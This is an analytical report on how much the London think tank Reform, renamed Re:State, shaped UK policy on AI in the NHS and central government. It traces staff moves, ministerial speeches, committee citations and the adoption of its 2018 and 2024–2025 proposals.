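# How far the think tank Reform (now Re:State) shaped UK policy on AI in public services

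## What Reform is, where its staff went and which ministers it reached

Reform, now called Re:State, is a London think tank that studies how the British state runs public services and tries to persuade ministers and officials to run them better. Its researchers have written about artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s, first in the National Health Service (NHS) and later in central government departments. It is hard to establish whether government acted on this work, because think tanks have no formal power and much of their contact with ministers is private.

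Nick Herbert, later a Conservative MP, and Andrew Haldenby founded Reform in 2001. Haldenby had worked in the Conservative Research Department in the 1990s and was Reform's director from 2005 to 2019. In 2004 Reform took its present legal form, a company limited by guarantee with charitable status, under the name Reform Research Trust. A British charity may argue for policies but may not back a party. Re:State's *Re:Think* (2025), a collection of essays on remaking government, describes the trust as "strictly non-party" and points to its cross-party advisory board.

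The trust gets its money from corporate sponsorship, mostly of events, and from individual donations and some competitive grants. In November 2022 Who Funds You?, a project that grades think tanks on openness about their donors, gave it a B, meaning it had named at least 85% of those who gave more than £5,000. Some sponsors have a commercial interest in the subjects it covers. For example, the consultancy Accenture supported *The Scaling State*, a report on AI in Whitehall. The trust keeps editorial control over its publications.

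Reform became Re:State on 19 May 2025 because people were confusing it with the political party Reform UK. The trust had objected in November 2020 when the Brexit Party proposed to call itself Reform UK, but the Electoral Commission approved the party's new name in January 2021. In *Ex-cab sec and politicians share ideas to reform the state* (Markson, 2025), the think tank's director, Charlotte Pickles, explained that members of the public then began writing to it to offer themselves as election candidates or to ask about donations they had made to the party. The shared name also makes the think tank's influence harder to trace, because a search of recent official documents for "Reform" mostly finds the party or the ordinary noun.

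Re:State marked its new name by publishing *Re:Think*, a collection of essays by 19 public figures. According to Markson, they include Mark Sedwill, head of the civil service from 2018 to 2020, and Mike Bracken, founder of the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and sets standards for online public services. Penny Dash, then newly appointed as chair of NHS England, also wrote one. People of that rank are evidently willing to write for the think tank, but other evidence is needed to establish whether they take its advice.

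### Four kinds of evidence

A citation is a named reference to the think tank's work in a government or parliamentary document. It shows that someone who worked on the document knew the work and thought it worth naming. But officials also cite reports to support decisions they have already made, and select committees (groups of MPs or peers who examine policy and make recommendations that government may reject) routinely cite the people who give them evidence. A citation is stronger evidence of influence when the document endorses a specific proposal than when it borrows a figure or a phrase.

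Job moves are evidence of a personal link. A researcher who leaves a think tank for a government post brings its arguments along and gives former colleagues a contact there. The link matters more if the new job covers the same subject as the old research, and the researcher can only bring proposals that the think tank had already made. Someone who moves from a department to a think tank knows how departments work, which may make its proposals more practical but does not put them in front of a minister.

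Meetings show that a think tank has access to ministers. When a minister speaks at its conference, the minister's own office has written the speech and the hosts mainly listen. A private roundtable is more likely to change a minister's mind, because the minister may hear an argument and have to answer it. It is also harder for an outsider to check, because there is seldom a public account of what anyone said.

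Adoption here means a government decision that matches a proposal, whether or not the proposal caused it. Ministers and a think tank may both be following the same official review or foreign example, or repeating what most specialists already believe. A match would be strong evidence of influence if the government adopted an unusual proposal soon after publication and acknowledged it. Matches on better data or more digital training for civil servants would be weak evidence, because so many organisations ask for both.

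### Staff who moved into and out of government

The best-known people to go from Reform into government had no connection with its work on AI. Liz Truss was a deputy director before she entered Parliament in 2010, and she became Prime Minister in September 2022. Nick Seddon, another deputy director, went to Downing Street in May 2013 as David Cameron's senior policy adviser on health and social care. Both left Reform years before it published its 2018 report on AI in the NHS. Their careers are good evidence of Reform's standing in Conservative circles, but not of its influence on AI policy.

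Eleonora Harwich is the clearest case of a Reform researcher who took an AI role on the government side. She joined Reform in 2015, according to Aging Analytics' *Eleonora Harwich*, and led the 2018 report as head of digital and technological innovation. She later also became director of research. While at Reform she sat on outside bodies concerned with AI, one of which gave her a channel into the health service before she worked there. AIMed's *Eleonora Harwich* lists the AI committee of the British Standards Institution, which writes the country's technical standards, and the advisory board for the AI programme of an Academic Health Science Network, one of the regional bodies that spread new technology in the NHS.

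Harwich became Head of Collaborations at the NHS AI Lab, a unit the government announced in 2019 to help bring AI into health and care. Life Science Integrates' *Ele Harwich*, a speaker's biography for an event in November 2023, confirms the move from Reform. It credits her with publishing two reports at the Lab, one on evaluating medical devices that use AI and one on developing and deploying them across jurisdictions. By then she had left for Newmarket Strategy, a consultancy that advises digital health companies on regulation and on selling to the market. She was still there two years later as a senior director, according to her biography from GRC World Forums, *Senior Director, Newmarket*. That biography calls her former employer Re:State, the name Reform adopted after she left.

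Neither biography gives the date she joined the Lab, which must fall between 2019 and November 2023. Her work at Reform was closely related to the Lab's, since she had co-authored papers on regulating data-driven technologies and on the commercial use of health data. Her link is therefore far stronger than Truss's or Seddon's. However, the Lab existed before she joined, so her appointment cannot explain why the government set it up, and a head of collaborations does not decide national policy. The Lab might also have hired her for her expertise on AI in health care, without any interest in Reform's recommendations.

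Pickles moved mainly the other way, from government to Reform. She was policy director at the Centre for Social Justice, another think tank, and then expert adviser to Iain Duncan Smith, the Work and Pensions Secretary, during the coalition government of 2010 to 2015. Her biography on the government's website, *Charlotte Pickles*, records that she later became Reform's deputy director and head of research, left to edit the comment site UnHerd, and returned as director. It lists her subjects as welfare and pensions, criminal justice, poverty and service delivery. She is also a member of the NHS Assembly, which advises the health service's leaders, and a second official page, also headed *Charlotte Pickles*, gives "Committee member" as a previous government role. None of these is an AI post. She was still Reform's director in November 2025.

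Two other researchers, Joe Hill and Sean Eke, worked on technology. Hill was policy director in November 2025, when Re:State congratulated him on winning an award as think tanker of the year. By October 2026, Simon Kaye was signing the organisation's weekly newsletter as Director of Policy and Research (Kaye, 2026, *The Re:View 16 October 2026*). Hill may have left, or Re:State may only have rearranged its senior posts. Hill's present job and any move by Eke are unconfirmed, so neither man is counted here as evidence for or against a link with government. Harwich's is the only confirmed move from Reform into a public-sector AI role.

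### The advisory board

The trust also has personal links through its advisory board, whose members lend it their experience and, presumably, their contacts. A list from about 2021 includes the Labour MP Dame Meg Hillier, the former Labour minister Caroline Flint, the Conservative peer Nicky Morgan and Katie Perrior, a former Downing Street director of communications. It also includes two former senior civil servants, Dame Clare Moriarty and Sir Peter Gershon, as well as the financier Björn Savén, the journalist Robert Nisbet and Deborah Cadman, then chief executive of the West Midlands Combined Authority. Re:State still described its board as cross-party in May 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the same people sit on it at the end of 2026, and some have probably left since the list was made.

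Hillier is the most interesting name on the list because she held an influential position in Parliament at the time. From 2015 to 2024 she chaired the Public Accounts Committee, which checks whether departments spend money well and has repeatedly examined their troubled computer projects. She then became chair of the Treasury Committee. That gave Reform a connection with the MPs who scrutinise government, though not with ministers. For this connection to influence AI policy, a committee report would have to take up a Reform proposal and the government would have to accept it. Morgan had a more direct link to technology, as she had been Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in 2019 and 2020, when that department led on much of digital policy. But she was out of office by the time of the list, and an adviser who used to run a department can arrange introductions there but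 can't make its decisions.

### Ministers at Reform's events

Ministers from three parties have spoken at the think tank's conferences, so its access did not depend on one party being in power. The earlier speeches were mostly about money. In *Address by the Chief Secretary to the Treasury* (2013), Danny Alexander, a Liberal Democrat, thanked Reform for its help with that year's Spending Round, which set departments' budgets for 2015–16. His thanks are unusual in connecting Reform with a particular government decision, though that decision had nothing to do with AI.

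David Gauke, a Conservative who later succeeded to Alexander's post of Chief Secretary to the Treasury, spoke to Reform in July 2016, during his first week in the job. In his speech, *Good governments are always looking to reform*, he praised the think tank's work on value for money and said he expected to learn from it. He presented technology as a way to save money, saying that government had saved more than £60 million by merging 685 websites into gov.uk and had cut about 170 questions from the Carer's Allowance application when it moved online. Departments had already achieved these results, and he did not attribute them to Reform.

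Digital government was the main subject seven months later, when Ben Gummer, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, addressed Reform's annual conference. It was at least his second speech to the think tank in a few months. The government put the text online on 10 February 2017. Gummer, in *Government at your service*, told the audience that he would publish the Government Transformation Strategy, a plan to rebuild the systems behind online services, in about half an hour. He also announced that the government would appoint a Chief Data Officer, with a Data Advisory Board to support the post. The new officer was to have four tasks:

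- to supervise open data policy across government
- to organise data analysis and better sharing between departments
- to deal with ethics, legislation and public trust
- to make sure that government had people with the right skills to manage and use data

Gummer, the minister responsible for digital government, chose a Reform event to announce his main policy, and the head of GDS, Kevin Cunnington, attended. This suggests that Reform had impressive access, but officials had already written the policy. Gummer said his team had been working on the strategy for several months, and he thanked the trade paper *Computer Weekly* for previewing it. He did not credit any Reform report with the idea of a Chief Data Officer. He also said little about AI. The closest he came was data science, with the example of the Food Standards Agency using Twitter posts to predict norovirus cases with 72% accuracy.

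The closest contact on AI came nine years later, under Labour, when Darren Jones gave the keynote at Re:State's annual conference, held at BT's head office. *Move fast. Fix things*, the text of another of his speeches, lists him as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister. In the keynote, which the government published as *Remaking the state* on 1 July 2026, Jones said that Re:State had done "very important thinking" on technology and the state. He spent much of the rest of the speech on the No10 Innovation Fellowship, which recruits specialists in coding, data science and AI and places them in departments. He said that one fellow had gone to Wandsworth prison and within months built AI tools that took over parts of officers' work, and that other prisons were beginning to use some of them.

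Jones then complained that such projects were still the exception, partly because of the "deadweight of legacy IT", the old computer systems on which departments still depend. He credited the phrase to a recent Re:State report. Because the speech is a government document, this is a citation as well as a contact, and it concerns technology directly. The citation is slight, though, because Jones used the phrase to describe a problem officials already knew they had and attached no new policy to it. He could not have announced one anyway, because Keir Starmer's government was near its end. He told the audience that he might be out of a job within a couple of weeks and had instructions to announce nothing.

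The technology policies he did describe were already under way. He had announced the expansion of the fellowship in January, along with a National School of Government and Public Services to train civil servants, and the government had separately committed to AI training for all civil servants. He evidently admired Re:State and quoted it, but he openly disagreed with it on another subject. Re:State had opposed his plan to require a delivery unit or similar team in every department. He kept the plan and defends it at some length in *Remaking the state*.

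A second cabinet minister, the Communities Secretary Steve Reed, spoke at what seems to have been the same conference. The official text, *Remaking the State Annual Conference 2026* (Reed, 2026), has the same publication date but does not name the host. Reed spoke about transferring power from Whitehall to mayors and neighbourhoods, so the speech adds nothing on AI.

Private contact is much harder to trace. Re:State's *Party Conferences 2026* (2026) advertised panels and roundtables at the autumn 2026 conferences of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and Reform UK. Think tanks commonly use such events to meet politicians, but the general announcement listed no subjects or ministers, so it does not show that any minister discussed AI at one. Re:State also invites people who have recently left government. Kaye advertised a panel on the future of the civil service for 10 November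 2026 with Sarah Munby, the former top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the government's central digital teams. Munby could explain how DSIT reached its past decisions, but she no longer has a role in making them.

Departments publish transparency returns that list ministers' meetings with outside organisations and the brief purpose given for each. The contacts described here come from speeches and event notices, not from those returns, so the number of private meetings that Reform or Re:State had with ministers about AI remains unknown. Even a full count from the returns would miss meetings with the junior officials who draft most policy, because the returns do not cover them.

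## The 2018 report on AI in the NHS

Reform's published work is easier to trace than its private meetings. Reform published its report on AI in the NHS in January 2018. A select committee cited it within five months, and the health department later adopted a policy much like one of the report's main recommendations.

In 2017, Reform published a report on automating public-sector jobs. *Reforming the NHS with AI* (Dent-Spargo, 2018) presents the NHS report as a continuation of that work. It is unconfirmed whether any official document took up the 2017 report.

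### What Reform proposed

Eleonora Harwich, who later joined the NHS AI Lab, and Kate Laycock wrote *Thinking on its own* for Reform. The report starts from the Five Year Forward View, an NHS plan to reduce differences in people's health, raise the quality of care and close the gap between the service's costs and its funding. Harwich and Laycock argued that AI could help with all three. Software could pick out people likely to fall ill, help doctors read scans and take over some administrative work. But they did not want the NHS to plan its services around the technology, which they called "an enabler not the vision".

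Much of the report explains why the NHS was not ready for AI. Machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in examples, needs a lot of consistent data. The NHS still kept many records on paper, and hospitals used different IT systems that could not easily exchange information. Patients were also wary, with only 41% of people trusting their GP surgery to use their data appropriately and 35% trusting the wider NHS.

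The report makes 16 recommendations, many of them about data. Harwich and Laycock wanted the NHS to finish digitising its records and to produce all new data in machine-readable form. They wanted suppliers to build IT systems that could exchange records from the start. They also wanted NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national data and IT systems, to list datasets, such as medical images, on which companies could train their algorithms under set conditions. They wanted it to make NHS organisations submit data to its data quality maturity index, a regular check on the quality of their records.

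Reform asked NHS England and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, to write a framework for buying AI systems. The framework was meant only to stop the NHS from buying products that staff would find hard to use.

Companies were already using NHS data to design AI products, and Harwich and Laycock thought the NHS should share in the long-term gains, perhaps through agreements to split profits and risks. They recommended that the Department of Health and the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body, write a national framework of conditions for generating commercial value from patient data. NHS Digital would then work with local NHS organisations to apply it.

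Most of the other recommendations concerned safety. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, would examine an algorithm's training data before certifying it and test it for bias.

Reform acknowledged that several of these ideas were not new. It took the recommendation on exchanging records from the 2016 Wachter review of NHS computing. It also noted that Sir John Bell's Life Sciences Industrial Strategy, written for the government, already promoted a framework to realise the value of NHS data. Reform added detail on which bodies should write the framework and how local organisations should adopt it. A later government framework could therefore have come from Bell's strategy without any help from Reform.

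### The launch and the committee hearing

Norman Lamb, the Liberal Democrat MP who chaired the Commons Science and Technology Committee, spoke at the report's launch, according to MobiHealthNews' *Report sets out 'practical way forward' for the NHS to harness AI*. Sharman (2018) reported in *The Independent* on 11 January that Lamb backed the recommendations and wanted the NHS to get a "fair deal" from technology companies. His committee had been investigating how organisations use algorithms to make decisions since September 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making inquiry*, so Reform's report did not prompt that work. Lamb had publicly endorsed the report before his committee cited it, so the citations are good evidence of Reform's access but weaker evidence that the report persuaded anyone new.

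NHS Digital (2018) responded to the report almost at once. In a comment issued on 12 January, its director of data, Daniel Ray, agreed that "we need to get the data right" before the NHS could benefit from AI. The comment is a clear official citation of the report, but it committed NHS Digital to little. Ray said NHS Digital was encouraging its partners to use the data quality maturity index, whereas Reform had asked for submissions to be compulsory.

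Harwich appeared before Lamb's committee on 16 January. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) lists three other witnesses: Dominic King of DeepMind Health, part of Google's AI company; Ian Hudson, the chief executive of the MHRA; and Harry Hemingway, a health data researcher at University College London. Lamb questioned Harwich first because she had just produced a report. She described uses such as reading mammograms and scheduling operations. She later warned that poor data could worsen health inequalities and argued that existing regulators should oversee algorithms in their own sectors, instead of one new regulator overseeing them all.

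King was more cautious about the technology. He said he would struggle to name one example of the advanced AI DeepMind was building that the health system had deployed at scale, with robust evidence that it worked. Hudson told the MPs that the MHRA was already preparing guidance with NHS Digital on what it expected of medical algorithms. Reform had just recommended that the same two bodies form a team to develop a framework for safe and ethical AI. Guidance from them would have looked like a response to Reform, even though they had started work on it before the hearing.

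The MPs spent a good part of the session on what the NHS should get in return for its data, with a particular case in mind. In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs hospitals in London, had given DeepMind access to 1.6 million identifiable patient records and received no money for them. Darren Jones, then a Labour backbencher and later the minister who praised Re:State's work in 2026, asked King whether that had been right. King replied that the project was a service for treating patients and did not involve AI research. Jones was unconvinced, saying that in his earlier commercial career it would have been very odd for a client to offer such a valuable source for free.

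Lamb then suggested that the NHS should not leave such deals to individual trusts, and asked whether there should be "some sort of framework". Hemingway strongly agreed. Harwich had proposed exactly that in her report but did not say so. When another MP, Neil O'Brien, brought her into the discussion, she said that data had value but that patients would benefit only if its quality was high. Lamb had spoken at the launch days earlier and may well have had Reform's proposal in mind. He could also have got the idea from Bell's strategy, which both Hemingway and King mentioned during the session.

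### What the committee took from Reform

The committee published its report on 23 May 2018. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* cites Reform or Harwich in four paragraphs of its chapter on how organisations use algorithms. Three of these citations are slight:

- Paragraph 14 uses Reform's report for the NHS's reliance on paper files, and for the prediction that machine learning would be "sparse" there without digitisation.
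- Paragraph 16 repeats Reform's point that people do not always understand what happens to their data.
- Paragraph 17 refers to Harwich's evidence that the NHS was moving to standard clinical codes, the labels that record a patient's condition.

All three points are background. The committee had similar evidence on the state of NHS records from other organisations, and its conclusions do not depend on Reform having supplied these points.

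Paragraph 28 is more substantial. It summarises Reform's argument about the commercial value of patient data and quotes the recommendation for a national framework in full. Harwich had not put this proposal to the MPs at the hearing, so the committee must have taken it from the written report, which someone had evidently read closely. The committee's footnote gives the page numbers.

The committee's recommendation comes three paragraphs later and does not mention Reform. The committee recommended that the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, commission a review from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, or from other experts. The review would design a procurement model for algorithms that public bodies develop with private companies, so that the public sector gets full value from them. The committee wanted this model to cover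 the whole public sector, whereas Reform wanted the health department and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to write rules for the NHS. Reform had also asked for a procurement framework, but its purpose was to keep awkward software out of hospitals, so the shared word "procurement" is not a sign of influence.

Reform and the committee are much closer on data trusts, arrangements under which organisations share data on agreed terms with independent governance. The idea came from Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's 2017 review of the AI industry for the government. Reform suggested that the NHS and industry could use data trusts to agree on how to generate commercial value from data. The committee asked the government to explore them as "a forum for striking such algorithm partnering deals". It had described Reform's version just before making this recommendation, which is the best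 evidence that Reform affected one of the committee's recommendations. However, Reform added only a little to what the government already intended. An official, Oliver Buckley, told the committee that data trusts would ensure "a fair sharing of the value" that organisations derived from the data, and he traced the idea to the 2017 review.

The general argument behind the recommendation owes more to the Royal Statistical Society than to Reform, which was one of several voices making it. The society's representative, Hetan Shah, put the case to the committee before Reform did. He told the MPs that the public sector underestimated its own position. He said the NHS had been "seduced by the magic of the algorithm company" even though the NHS had a monopoly on the valuable dataset. He advised public bodies to avoid exclusive contracts and to demand more transparency from companies. The committee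 quoted him at greater length than Reform, and its conclusion that the government should negotiate for better services and for transparency, and "not simply accept what the developers offer", closely follows his evidence.

Two other parliamentary documents cover similar ground. The Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* shortly before the Commons committee finished its own report, and POSTnote 637 is a later briefing on AI and healthcare from Parliament's science and technology office. It is unconfirmed whether either cites Reform, so neither counts here as evidence for or against Reform's influence.

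### What the government did next

The government replied to the Commons committee on 10 September 2018. It said that the Crown Commercial Service regularly reviewed where public bodies might need commercial agreements and would explore the points the MPs had raised, but it did not promise the procurement review. Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported that the government appeared to reject the review, while The Register's *MPs' proposal to cash in on public-private algos given a solid 'maybe'* (2018) called the reply a tentative acceptance without firm commitments.

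The government was warmer about data trusts, which it suggested in its reply as a possible way to handle deals between public bodies and companies. But it had already committed to the idea two months before Reform published its report, when the November 2017 budget set aside £75 million for the main recommendations of the Hall and Pesenti review, including exploratory work on data trusts. Neither Civil Service World nor The Register mentions Reform in its account of the reply, and it is unconfirmed whether the reply itself does.

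Meanwhile, on 5 September 2018, the health department published its own initial code of conduct for data-driven technology, which Osborne Clarke's *Digital innovation in the NHS* (2018) describes as a set of principles for technology providers and commitments from the department. A revised version followed in February 2019. Its tenth principle, UKTN (2019) reported, is that commercial terms should share the benefits of a partnership fairly. Reform wanted something close to this, but so did Bell, Shah and Lamb. It is unconfirmed whether either version of the code names Reform. The department did credit at least one outside body in the revised code, citing ethical principles from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2015 report on health data, according to the council's *Government 'Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology' references Nuffield* (2019).

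Reform published a second report on NHS data in December 2018. *Making NHS data work for everyone* (2019), a summary posted the following month, explains that companies bring technical skill to these partnerships while the NHS brings data and medical expertise. Reform looked at the partnerships that NHS organisations were already forming and recommended a strategic national approach to the problems they raised. The health department also published the first draft of its principles for NHS data deals in December. Given the timing, Reform's second report can hardly have prompted the draft, although officials could have read the report before they revised the principles.

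The revised principles, published in July 2019, are the closest the government came to adopting Reform's national framework. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Creating the right framework to realise the benefits for patients* (2019) sets out five principles. Any use of unpublished NHS data must aim to improve patients' health or care, or the running of the NHS. NHS organisations must agree fair terms for themselves and for the service as a whole, and must not give any company exclusive access to raw data. They must also be open about their agreements and obey the law on privacy and security. The department also promised a national centre of expertise to give NHS organisations commercial and legal advice and to write standard contracts. The centre would sit in NHSX, a new unit in charge of digital policy for the health service.

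This is broadly what Harwich and Laycock had asked for 18 months earlier. They wanted the health department to write national conditions for commercial deals, and the local organisations negotiating those deals to get help. Reform had wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to co-write the conditions and NHS Digital to provide the local help, but the department wrote the principles itself and gave the advisory role to NHSX. The ban on exclusive access matches Shah's advice to the MPs.

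The match counts as adoption, but it is weak evidence that Reform caused the policy. Bell's strategy had promoted such a framework first, and the Royal Free case had given ministers a reason to want one. The department's document does not mention Reform. It says the department consulted the NHS, medical research charities, patient advocates, health professionals, researchers, regulators and industry experts on the draft, but does not name any think tank. At most, Reform helped keep the idea under discussion between Bell's strategy and the department's first draft.

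NHS England tells NHS organisations to follow the principles when they form partnerships with industry. It admits that not every trust has the expertise to negotiate these deals, so the health service has often got less for its data than it could have.

Reform is harder to credit because the government did not adopt its more unusual proposals. Harwich and Laycock wanted a chatbot to guide people through the NHS's rules on data, and they wanted every organisation using AI in the NHS to explain on its website what the system was for and what data it used. The 2019 principles include neither proposal, and none of the committee's four citations concerns them.

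## The 2024 to 2026 proposals for AI in Whitehall

Reform's later reports on AI concern Whitehall, the central departments of government. Their influence is easier to test than that of the NHS report because they propose a new organisation, a senior post and a sum of money. The government later took steps resembling several of these proposals, but in most cases ministers had started before Reform published, or someone else had already proposed something similar.

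### The 2024 report

Reform published its main proposals on 4 September 2024, two months after Labour came to power. In *Getting the machine learning*, Hill and Eke (2024) argued that government should stop waiting for better AI and make full use of tools that private companies already had. They blamed weak central leadership, gaps in funding, too much fear of risk, and "pilotitis", an interviewee's word for a growing number of AI trials that never spread to a whole service.

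The evidence for pilotitis came largely from interviews. *AI could transform Whitehall* (Eke, 2024) quoted one person who said that officials ran AI pilots because it made them "cool". Another described companies that won a tender, ran a successful pilot and never heard from the department again. These accounts are anonymous, and they do not show how many pilots stalled or how many of those should have continued.

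Hill and Eke wanted a Government Data and AI Service to take charge. Horton (2024), in *Think tank calls for Government "rewire" on AI*, reported that it would sit beside the Government Digital Service (GDS) as a separate part of the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which then set digital strategy for departments. The new service would be led by a Government Chief AI Officer and would absorb the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team that builds AI tools.

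The new service would also oversee a £1 billion AI Transformation Fund. Departments could use the money only for six uses of AI that Reform considered proven, including process automation and chatbots in call centres. Most of it would be spent on expanding pilots, and any pilot that met its success criteria would automatically get more money, without another round of bidding. Automatic funding was the most unusual of these ideas, so a government scheme that included it would be good evidence of influence. Eke put the possible savings from AI across the public sector at between £4.8 billion and £40 billion a year, a range too wide to show whether £1 billion was the right amount.

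Reform also asked for a new pay framework for AI specialists. Eke cited 2023 CDDO figures showing that 37% of the government's recruitment campaigns for digital jobs had failed.

On risk, he argued that officials expect perfection from AI while tolerating frequent failure in existing services. He quoted an interviewee who said that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had "plenty of humans in the loop" and still failed. But Horizon is an awkward example for someone who wants less caution, because the Post Office trusted the software's figures over the word of innocent branch managers and prosecuted them.

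### A change of emphasis in 2025

Five months later Reform put less weight on money. *AI and the productivity revolution in government* (Eke and Hill, 2025), sponsored by the consultancy Newton, drew on four roundtables with senior people working on AI in government. UKAuthority's *Eight ideas to boost the use of AI in government* quotes the report's conclusion that "the problem is mainly cultural". Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were cheap to buy, but civil servants had few incentives to change how they worked. Departments did not consistently expand successful pilots or learn from failed ones.

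Reform made eight proposals:

- a requirement for every department to report its plans for adopting AI
- a standard evaluation at the end of each pilot
- funding to expand successful pilots
- simpler buying rules for off-the-shelf products and small suppliers
- a competition across government for new uses of AI
- higher pay allowances for people with AI skills
- a standard training course for Grades 6 and 7, the managers just below the senior civil service
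- gradual improvements to old IT systems and data, alongside more AI in frontline services

The two reports are in some tension, and a minister who read both could fairly have asked whether the £1 billion was still necessary. But the cultural diagnosis has some outside support. In March 2025 a former official told MPs about a system that had passed its pilot evaluation and that ministers and the senior official in charge all wanted. The department's own digital team opposed it, which more money would not have changed, and the department never used it.

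### What government did, and when

Ministers already had a diagnosis much like Reform's six months before its first report, from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament. One of the three parts of the NAO's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) covered central plans for testing, piloting and scaling AI, and the barriers to doing so. According to the NAO's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, 70% of the public bodies it surveyed were piloting or planning AI, but few had it in wide use. Officials had been drafting a strategy for adopting AI since 2023. The NAO concluded that they needed a realistic plan for skills and funding, and had to deal with old IT systems and poor access to data.

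Days after the July 2024 election, the government had also announced that GDS, CDDO and i.AI would move from the Cabinet Office into DSIT, as DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence* confirms. Writing in September, Eke welcomed the move as a chance to give AI clearer leadership.

Merging the three teams into one enlarged GDS took longer. CDDO still had its own name in late January 2025, when the Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned one of its senior officials. Reform therefore had time to influence the merger, but ministers put i.AI inside GDS rather than creating the separate AI service Reform wanted.

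The enlarged GDS stayed in DSIT only until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and abolished the department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), GDS moves to an expanded culture department, while the Cabinet Office takes over AI adoption in the public sector. A new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI will set the overall direction. This separates AI from GDS, as Reform had proposed in 2024, but puts them in different departments. The announcement does not mention any think tank. The adviser is the nearest equivalent to Reform's proposed Government Chief AI Officer, though Reform wanted its officer to run a service. The tax authority, HMRC, has appointed its own Chief AI Officer, but it is unconfirmed whether the government ever created the central post.

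Reform's best chance of influence was probably the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. It came out on 13 January 2025, four months after the report on pilotitis. Clifford advised public bodies to "scan, pilot, scale", meaning they should look for promising uses of AI, test them quickly and expand the ones that worked, with central support. This is close to what Hill and Eke wanted. But ministers had already commissioned the plan in July 2024, and Clifford could have found the same problem in the auditors' report.

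The February 2025 report came too late to affect the plan. It also came two weeks after Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, presented Parliament with DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) and a blueprint for digital government.

The government tested its approach to scaling on projects called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, so at least one tool had gone well beyond a small trial. Central teams helped departments speed up delivery and gathered lessons for later decisions about AI. This was a looser arrangement than the automatic funding Reform had proposed.

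In March 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced a £3.25 billion Transformation Fund. It has almost the same name as the fund Reform had proposed and is more than three times the size, but it pays for public service reform in general. The Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* (2024) had also called for money to scale AI, proposing a £100 million fund for promising projects chosen by competition. The previous government had funded AI projects in its Spring Budget of 2024.

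DSIT told MPs in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) that 36 organisations had adopted a Digital Pay Framework. The letter presents the framework as part of a plan to double the digital workforce to 10% of the civil service by 2030, so it is much broader than the framework for AI specialists that Reform had in mind.

| Reform's proposal | What government did | Earlier source | Did government credit Reform? |
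|---|---|---|---|
| Government Data and AI Service, including i.AI (September 2024) | Moved GDS, CDDO and i.AI to DSIT (announced July 2024), then merged them | Ministers' own announcement | Unconfirmed |
| Government Chief AI Officer (September 2024) | Created a prime ministerial adviser on AI (July 2026) | None found | No |
| £1 billion AI Transformation Fund (September 2024) | Set up a £3.25 billion fund for public services generally (March 2025) | AI money in the Spring Budget of 2024 | Unconfirmed |
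| Automatic funding for successful pilots (September 2024) | Published "scan, pilot, scale" (January 2025), then ran the AI Exemplars | Auditors' report on scaling, March 2024, though not for automatic funding | Unconfirmed |
| Better pay for AI specialists (September 2024 and February 2025) | Extended a general digital pay framework to 36 organisations (by May 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
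| AI course for middle managers (February 2025) | Promised AI training for all civil servants (by July 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### What Parliament took from Reform

Reform has left a clearer mark on Parliament than on government since 2024. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, successor to the committee that cited the NHS report in 2018, opened an inquiry into the new digital centre and invited Joe Hill to its first hearing. The transcript, *Digital centre of government* (2025), shows that MPs had read some of Reform's work. Allison Gardner asked Hill about Reform's doubts over whether DSIT was the right home for GDS, and the chair, Chi Onwurah, mentioned Reform's six uses of AI.

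Hill, who had worked on technology spending at the Treasury, explained pilotitis to the MPs. He said the projects ministers mention to Parliament often turn out to be three months' work on a piece of software and a set of slides. DSIT's first projects for the digital centre were mostly things it already controlled, such as the gov.uk app, but he thought the large savings lay in the casework of departments such as the Home Office and HMRC. He did not press for the Government Data and AI Service, the Chief AI Officer or the £1 billion fund. When asked where GDS should sit, he said Reform was "relatively agnostic". By then, Reform seems to have stopped campaigning for its own design.

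The other witness on his panel, Rachel Coldicutt of the research organisation Careful Industries, was less convinced that AI was the answer. She worried that the government's plans would move money into new projects when it was already hard to fund services that worked. The same objection applies to Reform's fund, since a department has to pay to maintain every pilot it expands.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state*, published on 3 June 2026, quotes Hill, by then Re:State's director of strategy, on public sector spending on digital technology, a subject that has little to do with AI. He had told MPs that nobody had properly mapped this spending. He said officials tried every few years, found it slow work and gave up on doing it annually, though they "probably should". The committee then recommended that GDS make every department and public body disclose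 this spending each year.

This is the closest link between Re:State's evidence and a parliamentary recommendation since 2024, but Hill was not the committee's only source. Emily Middleton, a DSIT director-general, had told it that digital spending was seriously fragmented. The government rejected the recommendation. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government replied that existing financial systems could not produce annual figures and that it would consider improvements "over time". The government also failed to engage with a recommendation to appoint a Government Chief Digital Officer at the highest civil service rank. That post would have been broader than Reform's Chief AI Officer, but the reply suggests little interest in appointing a powerful official of either kind.

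The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee invited Re:State back after Burnham abolished DSIT. *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists Re:State's Simon Kaye as a witness on 15 September, beside Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, another think tank. The hearing came after the decision, so his evidence could not have shaped it.

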